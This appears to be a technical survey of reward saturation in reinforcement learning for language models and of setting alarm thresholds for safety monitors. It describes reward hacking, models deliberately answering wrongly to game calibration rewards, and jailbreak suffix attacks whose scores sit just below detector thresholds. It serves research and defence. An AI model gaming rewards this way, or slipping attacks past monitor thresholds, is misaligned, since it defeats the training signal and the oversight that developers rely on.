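Suppose a checker gives a solution to a maths problem a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and the model solves the problem with probability p. The rewards have a standard deviation of √(p(1−p)), which shrinks as p approaches 1. For each solution in a group, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) computes an advantage:

A = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

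Training makes solutions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If all eight solutions in a group are right, every advantage is zero. When each solution has probability p = 0.99 of being right, this happens in 0.99⁸, or 92%, of groups.

| Pass rate | Standard deviation of the reward | Groups of eight with equal rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.8% |
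| 0.9 | 0.30 | 43% |
| 0.95 | 0.22 | 66% |
| 0.99 | 0.10 | 92% |
| 0.999 | 0.03 | 99.2% |

At a pass rate of p = 0.99, most groups of eight with any wrong solutions contain just one. The wrong solution gets an advantage of −2.65 and the seven right ones get 0.38 each, so these groups produce sizeable updates, but they are rare. If training can change only the logit of p, the average gradient on it equals the average standard deviation of rewards within a group, which for groups of eight is 0.46 at a pass rate of 0.5 and 0.026 at 0.99. Updates are also rare on problems the model almost never solves, where most mixed groups contain one right solution.

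### Starting from a mistake

Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning*, looked for the rare mistakes a model makes on problems it almost always solves. They had a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters attempt each of the 7,500 training problems in the MATH dataset 128 times. It solved 2,455 of them every time and another 2,147 between 121 and 127 times. Their training runs drew 16 solutions per problem. For the 2,147 problems, between 41% and 88% of these groups of 16 would contain no mistake, depending on the problem.

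The method takes one wrong solution to each of these problems and cuts it off at nine points, from 10% to 90% of its length. The model tries to finish the solution from each cut. Training then starts from the cut where its success rate is closest to 50%, so the model has to detect the error and recover from it.

| Training problems | Average accuracy on five maths benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None | 40.6% |
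| The 2,147 problems, from the beginning | 40.7% |
| All of MATH | 40.9% |
| 2,147 new problems of medium difficulty | 44.0% |
| The 2,147 problems, from a partial mistake | 44.5% |

The model could evidently still learn from the saturated problems. Cutting every wrong solution at the same fraction of its length gave between 43.9% and 44.3%, so the exact cutting point matters little. But the method can't use the 2,455 problems with no recorded mistake, and adding the unsaturated MATH problems lowered the average to 42.3%. The trained model also gained slightly less than the others from a correct partial solution, perhaps because it had learned to rely less on earlier steps.

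### Accurate reward models that teach slowly

A reward model gives continuous scores, so exact ties are rare, but the differences can still be too small to learn from. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, define reward variance as the variance of the reward over the answers a language model would itself write to a prompt. If V is the average variance over the training prompts at the start, they prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

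V^(−1/3).

Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes this minimum ten times as long. The gradient and the higher derivatives all shrink with the variance, which keeps training from quickly speeding up. The bound applies to true quality as well as the reward model's score, however accurate the reward model is. Accuracy depends only on how the reward model orders answers, so a model that gives a poor answer 0.500 and an excellent one 0.501 has ranked them correctly, but a language model will learn little from the difference.

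To test this, Razin and colleagues trained a language model with 2.8 billion parameters against six reward models, using ArmoRM as a substitute for true quality. Five were ordinary reward models with variances between 0.314 and 0.630, after all the rewards had been put on the same scale. The researchers made the sixth by squeezing ArmoRM's scores together without changing their order, which gave it perfect accuracy and a variance of 0.111. True quality rose significantly more slowly with this one than with less accurate reward models. Across the six, the gain in true quality after one epoch had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and 0.94 with the average of variance and accuracy. These correlations are best read as an illustration of the theorem, because they come from only six reward models, one of which was built to show the effect.

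In the first few epochs, some of the ordinary reward models even worked better than ArmoRM itself, whose variance was 0.256. With longer training, true quality levelled off sooner under the ordinary reward models and sometimes fell. High variance makes a language model learn faster, including from the reward model's mistakes. In a second experiment, the reward model with the highest variance was inaccurate, so training against it produced the largest rise in its own score without a matching rise in true quality.

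None of this affects a developer who samples several answers and keeps the one with the highest reward, because only the order of the rewards matters for that choice. Razin and colleagues show that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for this method.

### When the language model itself is saturated

The gradient can also vanish when the rewards are far apart, if the language model nearly always ends up with the same one. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* studies models that may give up on a task. Success earns 1, an error earns 0, and falling back on a safe alternative, such as saying "I don't know", earns a value c in between. If the probabilities of success, fallback and error are p_S, p_F and p_E, the expected reward is

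J = p_S + c × p_F.

When these probabilities come from a softmax over three logits, the gradient for the success logit is p_S × (1 − J). Suppose c is 0.4 and the model falls back 98% of the time, succeeds 1% of the time and fails 1% of the time. The gradient is then about 0.006, even though success earns more than twice the reward of falling back. The paper proves that the gradient shrinks at least in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability of the dominant outcome.

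The proposed remedy, GracefulRL, maximises a different objective:

(1 − c) ln p_S + c ln(1 − p_E).

The first term goes to minus infinity as the probability of success approaches 0, and the second does so as the probability of error approaches 1. Both act as barriers that keep the model away from those extremes. In the example, the gradient for the success logit is now 0.594, about 100 times as large as before. It is larger because the slope of ln p_S is 1/p_S, which cancels the small factor p_S in the gradient, much as log loss cancels the slope of the sigmoid.

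However, a training run has to estimate this gradient from samples. GracefulRL estimates it by weighting each success in inverse proportion to the number of successes in its group. If none of the eight attempts in a group succeeds, they all get the same weight and the update is zero. At a success rate of 1%, this happens in most groups. The log barrier gives a rare success more weight than ordinary training would, but at least one attempt in the group still has to succeed.

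On a maze task, RLOO, an ordinary policy-gradient method, collapsed into always falling back at every tested value of c from 0.3 up. At 0.1 it almost never fell back. In Minesweeper with c = 0.5, RLOO neither won nor lost any games, while GracefulRL won 77.4% and hit a mine in 6.0%. A policy rewarded only for success won 67.4% and hit a mine in 17.0%.

For maths, the researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model to take its level of caution from the prompt. When the prompt told it always to attempt an answer, its error rate on AIME problems was 79.1%. At the most cautious setting, its error rate fell to 8.9%, while its success rate fell by only 3.1 points, to at most 17.8%. It must therefore have declined at least 73% of the problems, and nearly all the answers it withheld would have been wrong.

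### Why a KL penalty may not be enough

So far, the evidence favours rewards that keep the scores of different answers far apart. But a reward that never levels off encourages reward hacking, in which a model earns more reward without giving better answers. Developers usually rely on the KL penalty to prevent this, since it keeps the model close to its starting point.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the reward as true quality plus an error. It shows that the KL penalty can fail completely if the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential. A model can then reach an arbitrarily high reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the original model, and its answers may be no better than the original's.

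Suppose the chance that the error in an answer's reward exceeds t is 1/t². An error of more than a million then occurs once in 10¹² answers, and such errors average two million. If training raises their frequency to one in 100,000, the average reward rises by about 20, while the KL divergence is only about 0.00015. If the chance of an error above t were e^(−t) instead, getting the same rise from very rare answers would require a KL divergence of about 20, however extreme the answers were.

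Capping the reward of each answer prevents rare, extreme rewards from dominating the average. If no answer can receive more than 1, one answer in 100,000 adds at most 0.00001 to the average. The cap has to apply before averaging. If a sigmoid were applied to the average instead, a few extreme answers could still bring the result close to its maximum, leaving no incentive to improve the rest.

Rewards from actual reward models may not have heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues sampled 16,000 responses from a chat model and found that the rewards from Starling 7B-alpha, an open reward model, were roughly normally distributed. They also searched for strings of tokens with unusually high rewards. If the chat model had produced the best string 1% of the time, its average reward would have risen by less than 0.03, at a KL divergence of 13.35. They also prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent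 of quality, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty lets quality rise without limit. The independence assumption is doubtful because a reward model that scores long answers too highly makes errors that depend on the answer, and reward hacking can happen without heavy tails.

### The log-sigmoid reward

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, derive a reward that levels off from a definition of the goal. They call an answer good if a judge would prefer it to a reference answer to the same prompt. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability of that is sigmoid(r − r_ref), where r and r_ref are the two rewards. They want the trained model to produce each answer with a probability proportional to its original probability times its probability of being good. The optimal model under a KL penalty of weight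 1 multiplies each original probability by e raised to the reward, so the reward has to be

u = ln sigmoid(r − r_ref).

Subtracting the reference is necessary because adding a constant to the rewards of all answers to a prompt doesn't change which answers are preferred, but without the subtraction it would change the logarithm of the sigmoid.

u rises by 1 for each unit of r well below the reference, but soon flattens out above it and never exceeds 0. When training for helpfulness, the researchers set the reference at the 85th percentile of the starting model's answers. For harmlessness, they based it on variations of "I can't answer that".

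The logarithm also gives a natural way to combine rewards. Suppose one answer has a 90% chance of beating the reference on helpfulness and the same chance on harmlessness, while another has chances of 45% and 99%. Their raw rewards add up to the same total, because the second answer's high harmlessness makes up for its low helpfulness. If the judgments are independent, the first answer has an 81% chance of beating the reference on both counts, and the second has a 45% chance. Adding the transformed rewards favours the first answer by that ratio, 1.8 to 1. In experiments with a small PaLM 2 model, the transformed sum gave better results than the raw sum at every strength of KL penalty.

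### The sigmoid as a reward

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, leave out the logarithm and use the preference probability itself:

reward = sigmoid(r − r_ref).

The reference is a response from the model before reinforcement learning. Fu and colleagues base this choice on the principles that the reward should have a limit and that it should rise quickly at first and then level off. Their practical reason for the limit is that very large rewards make the critic hard to train. The critic is a second model used in Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), their main training method, and it learns to predict future reward by minimising a squared error. A bad critic leads to erratic updates.

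The next table gives the factor by which training on each reward multiplies the odds of a better answer over a worse one when the KL penalty has weight 1. The first column gives the chance that each answer beats the reference.

| Worse and better answer | Raw reward | Log-sigmoid | Sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 and 0.01 | 10 | 10 | 1.01 |
| 0.5 and 0.9 | 9 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| 0.99 and 0.999 | 10 | 1.01 | 1.01 |

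The raw reward rises by almost the same amount for all three improvements. The log-sigmoid barely rises for the last, which few people would notice. The sigmoid barely rises for either the last or the first, and the small rise for the first could be a drawback if the model starts out giving many very bad answers.

Fu and colleagues trained the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 for one epoch with each kind of reward, using a reward model that ranked about 70% of test pairs correctly. DeepSeek-V3, another language model, judged the results on two benchmarks. The win rate compares each trained model with the model before reinforcement learning and is adjusted for length.

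| Reward | Win rate, AlpacaEval 2.0 | Score out of 10, MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 50.0% | 4.56 |
| Raw | 0.1% | 1.93 |
| Standardised by running mean and spread | 0.03% | 1.51 |
| Clipped to one standard deviation around the running mean | 0.0% | 1.26 |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.6% | 4.82 |
| Rescaled between running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 4.88 |
| Centred sigmoid | 70.8% | 5.06 |

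The model trained on the raw reward became nearly useless. When asked for slides about chip design in aerospace, one such model strung together technical and space-related words that made no sense. Clipping probably failed because its limits follow the running mean, so the ceiling rises as the model finds answers with higher rewards.

The log-sigmoid's result is hard to reconcile with the consistent gains Wang and colleagues found. But they tried many strengths of KL penalty, while this comparison used only a very weak one, 0.005.

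The sigmoid makes less difference with GRPO, which has no critic. With Llama 3.1 8B, the win rate fell from about 0.68 to 0.52 under the raw reward and to 0.62 under the sigmoid. With Qwen3-4B, the raw reward finished slightly ahead, at 0.84 compared with 0.81 for the sigmoid. Fu and colleagues take this as evidence that much of the sigmoid's benefit comes from a stable critic.

GRPO's division by the standard deviation may be another reason. If four answers score 5, 6, 7 and 8 points above the reference, the sigmoid maps them to values between 0.993 and 0.9997. Dividing by their tiny standard deviation spreads them out again, to advantages of −1.64, 0.05, 0.68 and 0.91. The model therefore still gets a strong push toward the highest scores, even though the sigmoid was supposed to remove that push in this range.

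### Where to centre the sigmoid

A sigmoid in the wrong place can prevent learning from the start. Suppose the reference response to a prompt has a raw reward of 10, and the model's first answers score 9, 10 and 11. The table compares three versions of the reward for these answers and for one that scores 15, which the model might find later.

| Raw reward | Not centred | Centred at 10 | Centred at 13 |
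|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.99988 | 0.27 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| 11 | 0.99998 | 0.73 | 0.12 |
| 15 | 0.9999997 | 0.993 | 0.88 |

Setting the centre at 10 increases the difference in reward between the best and worst of the first three answers from 0.0001 to 0.46. The variance becomes about 17 million times as large, so the minimum training time in Razin and colleagues' bound is about 260 times shorter.

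With the centre at 13, the reward rises slowly at first and steeply later, when the model's answers already score well above the reference. Fu and colleagues tested a curve of this kind and found a low win rate early on and reward hacking later. In their experiments, centred curves consistently beat uncentred ones, and one reference response per prompt worked about as well as ten.

### When levelling off helps

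Low reward variance slows learning, yet a reward that saturates can produce a better model. These findings are compatible because they concern different answers. A model needs clear reward differences among the answers it writes now, but not a large extra reward for answers far above the reference, where the reward model has seen few examples and its scores are less reliable.

A sigmoid centred on the starting model's answers provides both. Its slope is 0.25 at the reference and 0.0066 when the raw reward is five points higher. Fu and colleagues compared the preference probability with the win rate according to DeepSeek-V3 and found that the two rose together until the probability reached about 0.8. Above that, the probability had little relation to quality. A probability of 0.8 corresponds to a raw reward only 1.4 above the reference, so even the centred sigmoid still rewards some increases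 in raw reward that have little relation to quality.

The flat part of the reward slows reward hacking but doesn't prevent it. With a reward between 0 and 1 and a KL penalty of weight τ, the optimal model changes the odds between two answers by a factor of at most e^(1/τ). This limit is 2.7 for τ = 1 and 22,000 for τ = 0.1, while an unbounded raw reward sets no limit. But at the weight of 0.005 that Fu and colleagues used, the limit is about 10⁸⁷, which hardly restrains the model. It would presumably reach a bad optimum if it trained for long enough. In their experiments the win rate held up over two epochs, and they say the main advantage is that developers have a longer period in which they can stop training safely. The best model from each run improved only slightly.

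Where the reward should level off therefore depends on the reward. If a checker can reliably distinguish a correct proof from a wrong one, the last 1% of failures is informative, and it makes sense to search for them as Kim and colleagues did. If a reward model can't distinguish between two excellent answers, it is better for their rewards to be nearly equal. Raising the reference as the model improves would restore the variance but also remove the ceiling, much as the running mean did in the clipping experiment. That is worth doing only if the reward model is still reliable for the new answers.

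### Rewards for stated confidence

Some developers also train models to state how likely their answers are to be correct. Ordinary reward models are poorly suited to this training. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025) attached confidence scores to answers at random and used reward models to compare them. When the same good answer appeared with a high and a low confidence score, ArmoRM gave the high-confidence version a higher reward 2,884 times and the low-confidence version a higher reward 89 times. For bad answers, the counts were 2,598 and 374. Training against such a reward teaches a model to claim high confidence regardless of its answer.

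The correction was to fine-tune the reward model to prefer high confidence on good answers and low confidence on bad ones. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, a Llama 3 model trained with the corrected reward had an expected calibration error (ECE) 6.44 points lower and accuracy 2.73 points higher.

If a program can check the answers, the developer can use a scoring rule instead. For a stated confidence c, the logarithmic rule gives ln c for a right answer and ln(1−c) for a wrong one, and the Brier score gives −(1−c)² and −c². Under both, the model's best policy is to state the true probability of being right. The logarithmic penalty for a wrong answer is 9.2 at a confidence of 0.9999 and grows without limit as c approaches 1, while the Brier penalty never exceeds 1.

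Used alone, either rule has a perverse solution: give an answer that is certainly wrong, state a confidence of 0 and collect the maximum score. Developers therefore add a reward of 1 for being right. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, work out when this is enough. If the weight of the Brier score is k and an honest model is right with probability p, its expected reward is

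p − k × p(1 − p).

A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0. For k = 1, the honest reward is p², which is never below 0. For k = 2 and p = 0.2, the honest reward is −0.12, so the model earns more by being wrong on purpose. The scheme avoids this incentive at every p only if k is at most 1.

The logarithmic rule has this problem at any weight. With k = 1, a model gains by deliberately failing whenever its chance of success is below about 65%. Tan and colleagues show that models do learn to fail deliberately on some questions in practical datasets. They also construct a reward that avoids this problem while still penalising wrong answers without limit as c approaches 1. The reward is c for a right answer and c + ln(1−c) for a wrong one. Its expected value for an honest model always rises with p, but it punishes overconfidence more than underconfidence, so it tends to make models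 too cautious.

### A penalty set by the user

In another scheme, the user names the accuracy they need, t, and the model either answers or abstains. A right answer earns 1, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer earns −t/(1−t). If the model is right with probability q, the expected reward for answering is

(q − t)/(1 − t),

which is positive exactly when q exceeds t. The penalty for a wrong answer is 1 at t = 0.5, 9 at t = 0.9 and 99 at t = 0.99.

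An earlier attempt to train one model this way failed because the model ignored the confidence target t. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traces this to GRPO's division by the standard deviation of each group's rewards. In a group with four wrong answers and four abstentions, the rewards are −1 and 0 at t = 0.5 and −9 and 0 at t = 0.9, but the advantages are −1 and 1 in both cases. The target can affect the advantages only in groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and those were rare.

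Without the division, the advantages in the example are ±0.5 at t = 0.5 and ±4.5 at t = 0.9, so the model can learn the difference. But at t = 0.99 they would be ±49.5, and a few such groups could dominate an update and make training unstable. He and colleagues therefore multiply all the rewards for a given target by (1−t)^b. The sign of the expected reward stays the same, so the model should still answer in the same cases. With b = 1, the penalty for a wrong answer is t, which is never more than 1.

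When b was fixed at 0, the abstention rate fluctuated sharply during training. Fixing b at 1 made the penalty for errors too weak early on, so the model hardly distinguished between targets. He and colleagues instead raise b steadily from 0 to 1 during training. As the target rose from 0.1 to 0.9, their 4-billion-parameter model's abstention rate rose from 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 68% to 81%.

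The model responded to the target but didn't always meet it, since 81% is short of 90%. On SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, accuracy fell short of the target by 38 points on average. The schedule may matter less than removing the division, because the fixed values of b gave broadly similar results on the test benchmarks.

### When the model never states a low confidence

A limited penalty doesn't help if the model's stated confidence has saturated before training begins. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) found that three open models stated a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of sampled answers. Reinforcement learning can only reward confidence values that the model samples. They also prove that if one confidence value has a probability of 1 − ε, the total gradient on the logits of all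 the values is at most 2ε under the Brier score.

Suppose a model answers a question correctly 30% of the time, but states a confidence of 0.95 in 999 of 1,000 attempts and 0.3 in the other one. The expected Brier reward is much better for 0.3 (−0.21) than for 0.95 (−0.63), but the gradient for the logit of 0.3 is only about 0.0004 because the model so rarely chooses it. The models that always fell back were stuck for the same reason. After reinforcement learning with a Brier reward, Qwen3-8B was 39.1 points less accurate on a harder maths benchmark than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7 points lower.

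Their remedy is to fine-tune the model before reinforcement learning. They sample 50 answers to each question and give each answer a target confidence halfway between the question's success rate and the answer's own score, which is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. For example, a wrong answer to a question that the model gets right 60% of the time has a target of 0.3. The model learns the confidence from all the answers but the reasoning only from the right ones. This fine-tuning lowered calibration error for all five reinforcement learning methods they tried and left accuracy about the same. 61% of the raw targets were exactly 0 or 1, because the model had solved many questions every time or never. The researchers drew equal numbers of examples for each target value so that the fine-tuned model would not start out saturated too.

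## Where should a monitor set its alarm threshold when scores pile up at the ends?

A monitor should set its alarm threshold using scores from harmless traffic, so that only a tolerable share of that traffic scores above it. This works whether or not the scores are calibrated. It fails when more harmless cases tie for the top score than the limit on false alarms allows. Harm is usually so rare that this limit has to be very strict, so even a small share of harmless cases at the top score can leave the monitor with no usable threshold.

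### Why most alarms are false

Suppose one prompt in 10,000 is harmful, and a monitor has 80% recall at a false positive rate (FPR) of 0.1%. In a million prompts, it catches 80 of the 100 harmful ones and flags about 1,000 of the 999,900 harmless ones, so only 80 of its roughly 1,080 alarms (7%) are real. The table shows how this share changes with the FPR when recall stays at 80%.

| FPR | False alarms per million prompts | Share of alarms that are real |
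|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99,990 | 0.08% |
| 1% | 9,999 | 0.8% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 7% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 44% |

By Bayes' rule, the odds that an alarm is real equal the prior odds of harm times the ratio of recall to the false positive rate (FPR). Raising recall from 80% to 100% at an FPR of 0.1% would lift the share of real alarms only from 7% to 9%. Keeping recall at 80% and cutting the FPR to a tenth would lift it to 44%. Monitors for rare harms therefore need thresholds among the highest one in 1,000 or one in 10,000 harmless scores, where saturation causes the most problems.

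An alarm that is right 7% of the time may be good enough if people review the flagged prompts, since 1,080 prompts are far easier to read than a million. It is much worse if the system blocks flagged prompts automatically, because it would block about 12 harmless prompts for every harmful one.

### Why accuracy and ROC-AUC mislead

A monitor that never raises an alarm classifies 99.99% of these prompts correctly, compared with 99.90% for the monitor with 80% recall. Choosing between them by accuracy would therefore mean choosing the useless one.

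A related problem is that the F1 score depends on how common harmful prompts are. A monitor with 80% recall and a 1% FPR has an F1 score of 88% when half the prompts are harmful, but 1.6% when one in 10,000 is. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) rejects F1 for this reason and reports recall at an FPR below 10%. When one prompt in 10,000 is harmful, that limit still allows about 1,000 false alarms for each harmful prompt.

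ROC-AUC doesn't depend on the base rate, but it averages the true positive rate over every possible FPR. The part of the curve below an FPR of 0.1% can contribute at most 0.001 to the area. A monitor that scores 90% of harmful cases above every harmless one and scatters the rest at random among the harmless ones has a ROC-AUC of 0.95. So does a monitor that scores every harmful case below the top 5% of harmless ones but above all the others. At an FPR of 0.1%, the first catches 90% of harmful cases and the second catches none.

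Real detectors can come close to the second pattern. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, tested four jailbreak detectors that use a language model's internal state. One of them, MTK, compares a prompt's hidden states with those of 1,600 reference prompts. On Llama 3, it had a ROC-AUC of 0.918 for a family of attacks that add an optimised suffix to a harmful request, but it caught only 0.2% of them at a threshold meant for a 5% FPR. On Llama 2, its recall on the same family of attacks jumped from 11% to 100% as the FPR rose from 5.4% to 7.6%, because the attacks' scores were packed into a narrow range just below the threshold.

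These attack prompts all made the same request, which could explain why their scores were so similar. But when Tehabsim and colleagues attached the suffixes to 850 different requests, recall on Llama 2 was also only 11%, compared with 94% without the suffixes. At a 1% limit, none of the four detectors averaged more than 42% recall across the twelve attack families on any of the language models.

### Setting the threshold from harmless traffic

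A developer who wants an FPR of 0.1% can set the threshold as follows:

1. Collect harmless conversations, say 10,000, from the traffic the monitor will face, leaving out any that it was trained on.
2. Score each conversation exactly as the deployed monitor would. If the monitor checks a conversation several times, keep the highest score.
3. Sort the scores from highest to lowest.
4. Multiply the number of conversations by the limit to get the number of false alarms allowed, which is 10 here.
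5. Set the threshold at the next score down, the 11th highest, and flag only what scores strictly above it.
6. Measure the FPR on a second set of harmless conversations.

The second step matters because each check is another chance of a false alarm. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, calculates that ten independent checks, each with a false positive rate of 5%, would raise a false alarm in 40% of harmless tasks. Checks on the same conversation are rarely independent, so the true figure could be anywhere from 5% to 50%. Using the highest score from each conversation avoids having to guess that figure.

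This procedure works the same with logits or probabilities, as long as the software hasn't rounded any scores. The sigmoid turns a higher logit into a higher probability, so the conversation with the 11th highest logit also has the 11th highest probability, and the same ten lie above it. A threshold of 12 on the logit scale is 0.999994 on the probability scale. But if the developer stores probabilities to four decimals, the threshold becomes 1.0000, and every conversation with a logit above about 9.9 has that same score.

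Even without rounding, a quantile threshold computed from logits can differ from one computed from probabilities, because many quantile functions in statistical software interpolate between neighbouring scores. The midpoint between logits of 8 and 14 is 11, but the midpoint between the matching probabilities is 0.99983, a logit of only 8.7. A new conversation with a logit of 10 would set off the alarm at the 8.7 threshold but not at 11. Using one of the observed scores as the threshold avoids this.

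### When scores tie

Suppose 2% of harmless cases and 60% of harmful ones score exactly 1. No fixed threshold can then give a false positive rate between 0 and 2%, as with guards that write only a few confidence values. If the limit is 1%, the monitor can't flag any cases, so its recall is zero, even though a score of 1 is 30 times as common among harmful cases as among harmless ones.

A second score that separates the tied cases is better than flagging half of them at random. Random flagging would give an FPR of 1% and a recall of 30%, but the same prompt would sometimes pass and sometimes not, so an attacker could try again. If rounding caused the ties, the original logits can serve as the second score. If the model itself gives many cases the same score, as some guard models that reason before answering do, the second score has to come from another source.

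Thorat and Caines (2025), in *DACTYL*, report an extreme case. They trained classifiers to recognise AI-written text and tested them on student essays from other datasets. For the best classifier trained with log loss, the lowest false positive rate (FPR) was 91.4%, with a recall of 85.7%. This suggests that most of the human essays shared the top score. A classifier trained to rank AI texts above human ones reached an FPR of 0.66% with a recall of 84.2%. The log-loss classifier had been slightly better on essays from their own dataset, so those results did not reveal the problem.

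Coarse scales also produce ties. The monitors that Pramod and colleagues tested rate suspicion from 1 to 10, which allows at most ten different scores, or 46 if the developer averages five ratings.

Ties can also come from missing outputs. A reasoning model may use up its token limit before it gives a score, and software may then record a default score. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, found that three reasoning models with a 16-token limit returned no valid scores in 100 attempts each. OpenAI's o3 needed about 46 tokens to give a valid score half the time on harmless prompts, and about 117 on harmful prompts with an adversarial suffix. With a limit between those two figures, the default score would go mostly to the attacks. Leong recommends treating an empty response as a monitor failure, not as a sign that the prompt is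 safe.

### How many harmless cases are enough?

If a monitor raises no false alarms on n independent harmless cases, we can be 95% confident that its false positive rate (FPR) is below about 3/n. A monitor with an FPR of p has a (1−p)^n chance of raising no false alarms on n such cases, and this chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. Showing that the FPR is below 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 harmless cases without a false alarm.

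Measuring an FPR takes more data than bounding it. The standard error of a count of rare events is about the square root of the count, so 100 false alarms give an estimate with a standard error of about 10% of its value. At an FPR of 0.1%, getting 100 false alarms takes about 100,000 harmless cases. The 95% confidence interval would then run from about 0.08% to 0.12%, and narrowing it to within 10% of the estimate either way would take about 384,000 cases.

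The cases also have to be independent. Ten attempts at one task, or ten rewordings of one prompt, tend to score alike, so they provide less evidence than ten unrelated prompts.

Nearly all real traffic is harmless, so it can supply enough cases to set a threshold, but treating all of it as harmless can distort a strict one. If one prompt in 10,000 is harmful, 100,000 unlabelled prompts contain about ten harmful ones. At a false-positive limit of 0.1%, the threshold lies just below the top 100 scores, so ten harmful prompts among them make little difference. At a limit of 0.01%, it lies just below the top ten, which could all be harmful. The threshold would then be much too high, and the monitor would miss attacks only slightly less blatant than those ten. Labelling the few hundred highest-scoring prompts would correct this.

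### Thresholds with a guarantee

A threshold that gives exactly 0.1% on one set of harmless cases may give more on the next, so some methods leave a margin. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, use conformal risk control to monitor a language model's output as it appears. If k of n harmless calibration sequences set off an alarm at some point, the threshold is acceptable when

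(k + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ ε,

where ε is the limit on the FPR. They choose the most sensitive threshold that meets this condition. The extra 1 in the numerator treats the next harmless sequence as if it would set off a false alarm. With 10,000 sequences and a limit of 0.1%, the method allows nine false alarms in the calibration set instead of ten. With fewer than 999 sequences, even k = 0 fails the condition, so no threshold is acceptable.

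The FPR is guaranteed to be at most ε only on average over all the calibration sets the developer might have drawn, and the developer has just one. In the example with 10,000 sequences and continuous scores, about 46% of possible sets would give a threshold with a true FPR above 0.1%, though usually not far above.

A stricter version keeps the FPR within the limit for all but a chosen share of calibration sets, such as 5%. Gao sets the threshold at the r-th highest score among m harmless cases, so the true FPR follows a beta distribution with parameters r and m − r + 1. Gao then picks the largest r for which the 95th percentile of that distribution is within the limit. For 10,000 cases and a limit of 0.1%, r is 5, so only four calibration cases may score above the threshold. The method needs at least 59 harmless cases for a limit of 5% and 2,995 for a limit of 0.1%.

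This caution can lower recall sharply when the calibration set is small. One of Gao's monitors, which detects high-stakes requests, had a ROC-AUC of 0.957 but a recall of only 64% at a threshold meant for a 5% FPR. With 69 harmless calibration cases, the method had to use the highest of their scores as the threshold, and the FPR on the test set was 0.7%. Much of the missing recall may therefore be due to the small calibration set more than to a weak monitor. For a web-browsing agent, Gao had only 23 harmless calibration cases, too few even for a 10% FPR limit, and left the alarm off.

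Neither guarantee requires calibrated probabilities. Uddin and colleagues say the same about their routing thresholds, but add that overconfident scores push the threshold to an extreme value, where the error rate varies more from sample to sample. Overconfidence alone can't cause this. If the scores keep their order, the same cases lie above the threshold however extreme it is, so any extra variation would have to come from ties or changes in the order.

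The guarantees also hold when scores tie, but the monitor can end up catching nothing. If 2% of harmless cases score exactly 1 and the limit is 1%, both methods choose a threshold that flags nothing. The FPR is then zero, which is within the limit, but so is the recall. In the experiments by Schirmer and colleagues, the FPR stayed within its limit on two sets of harmful conversations. Recall was close to 100% with a classifier trained to spot harm token by token, and below 80% with Llama Guard on conversations of several turns. The limits they list for one experiment run from 5% to 50%, so the results are little evidence of how well such monitors work at 0.1%.

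Both guarantees require the calibration cases to resemble the traffic the monitor will score. Conformal risk control assumes that the calibration cases and new cases are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would not change their joint distribution. Gao's version assumes that all cases are drawn independently from one distribution. A new group of users, a longer type of prompt or a change to the monitored model can break either assumption.

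### When thresholds meet new data

Tehabsim and colleagues set thresholds for a 5% false positive rate (FPR) on Dolly, a collection of curated instructions, then applied them to prompts that real users had sent to chatbots. MTK's FPR rose to between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the language model. They also tested a simple detector based on how unpredictable the text is. Of the 20 combinations of detector and language model, 19 exceeded the 5% limit on WildChat, a dataset of real conversations. The small size of the calibration set (200 prompts) wasn't the cause, because thresholds set on equally small samples of real prompts gave lower FPRs.

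New thresholds based on real prompts brought MTK's false positive rate back to between 3.2% and 5.4%, but its average recall on Llama 2 fell from 97% to 57%. Much of the recall at the curated threshold had therefore come from raising too many alarms.

Prompt length can shift scores even more. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that Google DeepMind uses on a language model's hidden states to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. At the same threshold, one probe flagged 1.1% of harmless short coding prompts and 82% of harmless long ones. This probe scores every token on 20 measures and adds up the highest value on each. The long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens, so each measure had far more chances to reach a high value. A probe that averages over ten tokens at a time before taking the maximum flagged 0.7% of the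 short prompts and 1.2% of the long ones.

Some thresholds work on datasets other than the one they were set on. *CARE* (2026) describes a system that checks medical summaries for omissions. When its developers applied thresholds from one dataset to another, the error rate stayed within the 15% limit in 19 of 20 cases and reached 15.5% in the other. The original thresholds had left a wide margin, which absorbed most of the change.

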